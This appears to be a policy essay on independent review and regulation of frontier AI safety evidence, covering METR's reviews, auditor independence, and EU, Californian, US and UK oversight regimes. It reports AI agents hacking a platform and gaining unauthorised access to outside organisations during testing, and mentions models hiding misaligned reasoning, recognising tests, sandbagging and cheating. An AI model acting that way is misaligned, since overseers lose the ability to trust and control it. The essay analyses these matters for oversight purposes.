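Anthropic first said that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake was apparently honest, but a reviewer with only the published report would not have known to ask the follow-up question that uncovered it.

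METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but thought some of the evidence was weaker than the company claimed.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks | Agreed | Expensive methods, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make it reliable at some hour-long software tasks, though this would still be too little for serious sabotage |
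| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agreed | Simple misaligned reasoning might never appear in writing |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | The model might recognise tests without mentioning it, so good behaviour in tests proves less |
| Nine routes to sabotage each add little risk | Agreed | For two of them, sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty |

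METR's final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, none of which METR thought would change the conclusion. An earlier draft had listed six significant and 17 minor issues, many of which Anthropic fixed before the final review. METR was less worried about the remaining gaps partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. The same gaps would be more concerning in the evidence for a stronger model.

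Some of METR's checks were limited. It wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers but managed to speak to only one, whose account broadly matched the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown between models.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version.

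METR has also used the checklist before a release. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's checklist answers made METR more confident in these results. Such answers are still the developer's own claims, and Anthropic's correction shows why a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind the important ones.

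### Threats to independence

Reviewers may go easy on a company that pays them. Before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. If all clients pay equally, an auditor needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could hardly stay below these limits without other work.

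Brundage and colleagues want research on alternatives, such as payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates, but only for losses they would have to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster is no worse for the insurer than a $1 billion one. A levy avoids this problem, as long as the companies that pay it do not choose the auditors.

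Outside reviewers who refuse payment still face some pressure from developers. METR relies on donations and takes no fees for its reviews, but developers give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also needs the developers' cooperation for its next review.

Short deadlines can weaken even an honest reviewer's work. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer limits testers to 500 tasks a day, this takes six days, and a team with a week has one day left to work out what happened. An update to the model during that week could invalidate the results.

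Part of the remedy is to examine a company's security and decision-making once or twice a year, so that reviewers can spend the final week before release on the new model. Anthropic has gone further by committing to embed outside evaluators in the company, according to ETV Bharat's report on METR's November assessment. These evaluators should have more time and context, but they may become reluctant to criticise staff they work beside every day.

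Control over publication is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic had the right to check METR's 2025 review for confidential information before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions, and Anthropic asked for no edits. Another company might use the same right to block a critical review. If six of ten reviews are favourable and companies block three of the four critical ones, six of the seven published reviews will be favourable.

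METR's agreements for its industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave companies no right to approve the text. Even so, the report cautions that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report even if the public got a shorter one.

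Reviewers and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, require everyone else to disclose theirs, and set waiting periods for people who move between developers and reviewers. Where a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could advise on narrow technical questions.

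Reviewers who work for the company they are reviewing can come under pressure from it. Some Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and 39% of those surveyed reported undue pressure from management. A former employee who now works for an auditor is more independent of the company, but may still have friends there, own shares in it or hope to work there again.

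### Developers' reasons for withholding material

Developers have good reasons to worry about security. Every extra person with access to a model's weights is another possible route for theft, and a detailed account of how a filter works could help someone defeat it. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. A reviewer's own tests can also go wrong. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

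These dangers justify setting strict conditions on access more than they justify refusing it. Reviewers can work on the developer's premises, on monitored computers, and see only the material their part of the review requires. The UK institute and Anthropic have tried software that lets a reviewer run tests without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For a leading model's weights, the practical choice is probably still between supervised access on site and no access.

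Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold material from a reviewer. Companies regularly show confidential accounts to auditors and business plans to possible buyers, under contracts that penalize leaks. The risk is greater when the reviewer also works for competitors, since someone who has seen a useful training method cannot forget it. In that case, the developer could ask for a separate team or a waiting period. Privacy law and export controls also impose some limits that a company cannot waive.

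Both are stronger reasons against publication than against confidential review. In 2025, METR read the passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report and judged the removals reasonable. Readers could not see the missing text, but they knew that an outsider had read it and checked whether it affected the conclusions.

Neither reason explains why a company would hide who reviewed a model, how long they had, what they could use, or whether the company could veto the result. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing, so companies can make at least some of these terms public.

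## What regulators can demand and what follows from a gap

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute see only what developers agree to show them. A regulator can use the law to demand safety evidence, and can sometimes stop a release. How much this achieves depends on what developers must submit and when, which standard applies, who judges the evidence, and what happens if it falls short. In most places the developer still judges its own evidence first, and the government sees it on release day or later.

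### Model reports in the European Union

Developers that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice agree to send model reports on their most advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They may redact a report only where national security law requires it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

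The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers much of what a reviewer would need to grade the evidence. Under it, the developer justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, states its safety margins, and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer also explains how each test worked and how the testers drew out the model's abilities, describes the limits of its safeguards, attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

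For each relevant test, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If something went wrong in 10% of the runs, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of those runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 30 would raise the chance to 96%.

The report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with the main justification without delay. The AI Office may therefore have no time to study the evidence before people start using the model. A late objection can still lead the developer to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but the developer can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

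Signatory developers have to use state-of-the-art methods, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk, apply them, and decide whether to proceed. If they find the risk unacceptable, they promise not to proceed until they have reduced it.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that this leaves important value judgments looking like technical details. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it cautiously counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. Another developer could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look less capable and therefore safer. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that each developer has to disclose what it chose and why. This would make developers easier to compare, though a reviewer would still have to decide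 which choices are good enough.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The AI Office can challenge a developer's judgment in stages. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and other information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a developer that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, to evaluate the model, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

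The burden of proof shifts between these stages. In the model report, the developer has to show that the risks are acceptable. The Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale. A report with many gaps could fail the Code's requirements without giving anyone a substantiated reason to think the model is dangerous. The only condition on restricting or withdrawing a model is the general one that the step be "necessary and appropriate". The courts may have to decide whether thin evidence alone would be enough.

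Under Article 93, if a developer offers during talks with the AI Office to add safeguards, the Commission can also make that promise legally binding and close the matter. This could require the developer to deliver planned safeguards that reviewers otherwise have to take on trust.

The AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first requests on 24 August. The safety questions covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU.

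By then, regulators had security incidents to ask about. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The platform was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

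In November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Fines for misleading answers can't solve that problem, because a developer can't report agent behavior it hasn't noticed.

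In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

Any case may depend on whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers say it does not. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, if there is a gap in what a developer knows before it starts testing a model or using it internally, the regulator could act on it only after the damage was done. The Code is broader because signatories promise to assess risks throughout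 development, but their model reports are not due until release.

Staffing is another limit. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, which would leave between two and seven people for each. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. METR took eleven weeks to examine one question at one company, so a unit of 36 will have to choose carefully which claims to check. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for more capacity to check claims, because the strictest duties rest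 on what developers declare about themselves.

### California's move from disclosure towards verification

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, relies on publication. Under the law as passed in 2025, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which European regulators may not have authority over.

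The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as a developer breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about a risk. The law does not set a minimum standard of evidence. A developer that releases a model despite knowing little about a danger has probably complied if it admits this and its framework allows the release, but hiding the gap would break the law.

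*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and makes them disclose the results, which public bodies can then check. This is a sensible start when nobody agrees on best practice, but the checking is less developed than the disclosure, and the report itself calls for California to strengthen its ability to evaluate. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

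California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in 2026 on independent checks of AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that would go much further. According to Random Length News, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the legislature adopted all this, a developer could no longer comply merely by following its own policy, and the state would have to write the standards that the field has so far failed to agree on.

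### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal in the United States

The federal government asks for access to the model itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

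In the 19 days between the withdrawal and the return, officials may have seen new test results, or Anthropic may have added a safeguard. Officials may also have changed their minds about the law or about trade, in which case there would be little to learn from the episode about safety evidence. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and another developer would need to know that to prepare its own submission.

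Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although licence applicants can normally look up the conditions. Semafor reports that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for judging cybersecurity risks, and does not plan to publish the details. The framework would reportedly cover only the most capable models from US developers. A developer can therefore know when to hand over its model without knowing what result would be good enough.

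Thirty days is still more notice than the AI Office gets. In thirty days, a team can repeat important tests or look for ways around a filter, but it can't repeat an eight-week laboratory trial like the one with biology novices.

### The British proposals

British law does not require developers to let the AI Security Institute test their models, and Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Developers also judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough.

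In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for legislation in *Guardrails for Growth*, which lists ten weaknesses. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, one is that companies do not have to complete independently scrutinised safety assessments before deploying high-risk systems. Others include the lack of agreed risk thresholds, legal powers to access models, independent checks on developers' claims, and safeguards for irreversible releases. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

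Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable. The institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training or tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

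This arrangement has a clear advantage over the European one, because the company would not choose the level of risk that the public has to accept. But it depends on ministers setting measurable limits. A limit such as "no unacceptable risk of sabotage" would leave the regulator arguing over the same definitions as before.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had drafted its own federal bill and shown it to lawmakers. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models, publish findings, and give independent evaluators access for regular reviews. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack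 or a loss of control over the AI.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the procedure for halting a release. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would report the danger within 72 hours. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. No other agency could order a halt.

A judge would have to hear both sides and could give reasons, which would make the decision easier to contest than an order from a single department. But judges are not experts in AI and would have to weigh confidential evidence quickly. The bill would also let companies pay their evaluators if the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence, and evaluators might be reluctant to raise an alarm about a company that pays them.

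The bigger weakness is in how the bill would treat missing evidence. An evaluator who finds a working plan for a weapon can take it to court, but finding that the developer never tested for weapons shows a gap in knowledge, not an imminent danger. Unless a judge could treat the missing test as a reason to stop the release, the bill would leave the burden of proof with the government. Its requirement that developers run tests would help only if someone could delay a release until they had done so.

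The table compares the rules in force with the proposals.

| Regime | What developers submit | When | Standard | Who judges | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Developer's own risk criteria; state-of-the-art methods | Developer, then the AI Office | Questions, evaluation, required safeguards, withdrawal, fines |
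| California, SB 53 | Public framework and risk summary | By release | Developer's own framework | Developer; the attorney general can sue | Penalties for false statements or a broken framework |
| California, November proposals | Independent test results | During training, development and deployment | State baseline | Independent testers and the state | Emergency shutdown, among other measures |
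| US federal | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Unpublished | Federal officials | No published rule; Commerce used export controls in June |
| UK at present | Nothing compulsory | Before release, if the developer agrees | Developer's own thresholds | Developer | Advice from the AI Security Institute |
| UK committee's proposal | Independently checked safety claims | Before deployment and after material changes | Limits set by ministers | New regulator | Delay, ban or suspension |
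| Anthropic's draft bill | Public test findings; access for evaluators | At regular reviews; alarms within 72 hours | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Evaluator, Commerce, then a judge | Court can halt the release |

### Choosing a response to a gap

A regulator with all these powers would still have to choose between them. Suppose the imaginary developer promised a filter that stops 99% of expert attempts to get help with weapons, but on 1 September the filter stops only 95%, so five attempts in 100 succeed instead of one. More tests would measure the failure rate more precisely but would not improve the filter. The regulator could delay the release until the filter improves, or let the developer release the model first to customers it has vetted.

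If the developer had never tested the filter, the regulator would not know whether it stops 99% of attempts or 50%. Requiring tests would then make sense, and the developer might need only a short delay. Refusal is hard to justify when the missing test takes two weeks, but easier when no known test could settle the matter and the possible harm is very large.

Releasing a model in steps limits access while the developer learns from its use. The Code's examples are limiting access to vetted users, widening it as monitoring results come in, and holding back the model's weights at first. Each step needs a condition to meet before the next, such as three months without a successful attempt to get help with weapons. Without such conditions, the developer may widen access on the dates in its sales plan. A limited release also reveals little about rare disasters, since a few hundred careful customers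 are unlikely to include the person who would misuse the model.

Publishing the gap is the mildest response and requires no power over the release. GAO has relied on it for two decades, and it has had some influence on Congress, but many programs still missed the standard. For AI, publication would help customers, insurers and lawmakers decide how much to trust a model. Attackers could also learn from it where the filter is weak, so a regulator might publish the size of the gap and keep the successful attacks confidential.

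How a regulator responds to a gap also affects what developers reveal. If every admitted gap leads to a refusal, a developer has a reason not to look for gaps. The Code addresses part of this problem by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator could go further and penalise concealing a gap more heavily than having one, roughly as SB 53 already does.

### The cost of blocking and the cost of releasing

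Releasing a dangerous model is usually a more visible mistake than blocking a safe one, because people can identify the victims of an accident but not the patients who would have been treated sooner with the blocked model's help. Regulators may therefore be too cautious about ordinary risks. Companies have the opposite bias, since they earn money from a release and may not pay for all the damage it causes.

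A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion of benefits in its first year, and the regulator thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is dangerous. A dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage if released to everyone. A three-month test would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fail a safe one 10% of the time. The regulator could also let vetted users have the model during the test, which would bring a fifth of the benefits of full release at a hundredth of the risk.

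| Decision | Expected benefit | Expected damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $2.00 billion | $5.00 billion | −$3.00 billion |
| Refuse for the year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test for three months, release if the model passes | $1.30 billion | $1.00 billion | +$0.30 billion |
| The same, with vetted users during the test | $1.40 billion | $1.05 billion | +$0.35 billion |

Waiting is the best choice here only for a certain range of initial estimates. Without the vetted users, immediate release is better if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 120. If the chance is above about 1 in 16, even a model that passes the test is too risky, and the regulator should refuse. Thin evidence makes it hard to tell where in this range a model lies.

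The quality of the test matters as much. If it caught only half of all dangerous models, a model that passed would still have a 2.8% chance of being dangerous. The expected damage would be $2.8 billion, more than the $1.5 billion of benefits in the rest of the year, so the regulator would have to refuse release even if the model passed, and the three-month delay would have achieved nothing. Before demanding more tests, a regulator should ask which result would change its decision.

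These sums count a dollar of benefit and a dollar of damage equally, which many people would reject when the damage includes deaths. They also leave out what happens after the first year. A regulator that wrongly blocks a model delays its benefits but can reverse the decision in the spring. A release is harder to undo, especially if the developer has published the weights.

A developer that justifies a release by pointing to a competitor's similar model has a weaker case before a regulator, because the regulator can apply the same requirement to the competitor.

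### Secret criteria

Semafor's article gives two reasons for not publishing the American criteria. First, early knowledge of what a model can do in cyberattacks may be strategically valuable, so the government would want to keep it private. Second, the science is so young that there may be little to publish. The article compares AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents and rules. Another possible reason, not taken from the article, is that a developer who knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them.

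Critics answer that governments do not approve medicines or test cars by secret methods. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from identifying a knowledge gap, because they cannot compare a developer's evidence with a requirement they have never seen. Developers cannot plan for the requirement either. If officials block one company's model and allow another's, neither the companies nor the public can tell whether the evidence differed or the officials favoured one company.

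There is a good case for keeping test questions, attack methods and findings about particular weaknesses secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the standard itself secret. A government could announce that a filter must stop 99% of expert attempts, name the office that decides, and allow an appeal without revealing any of the attempts. It can also publish an immature standard as a draft, as the FDA did with its approach to AI models in drug applications. The Commons committee holds that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and with what right of challenge.

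Officials could also briefly explain each decision. For the two Anthropic models, they could say in one sentence whether new tests, a new safeguard or a different reading of the law led to the models' return. Other developers would then know what to prepare, and an attacker would gain almost nothing.
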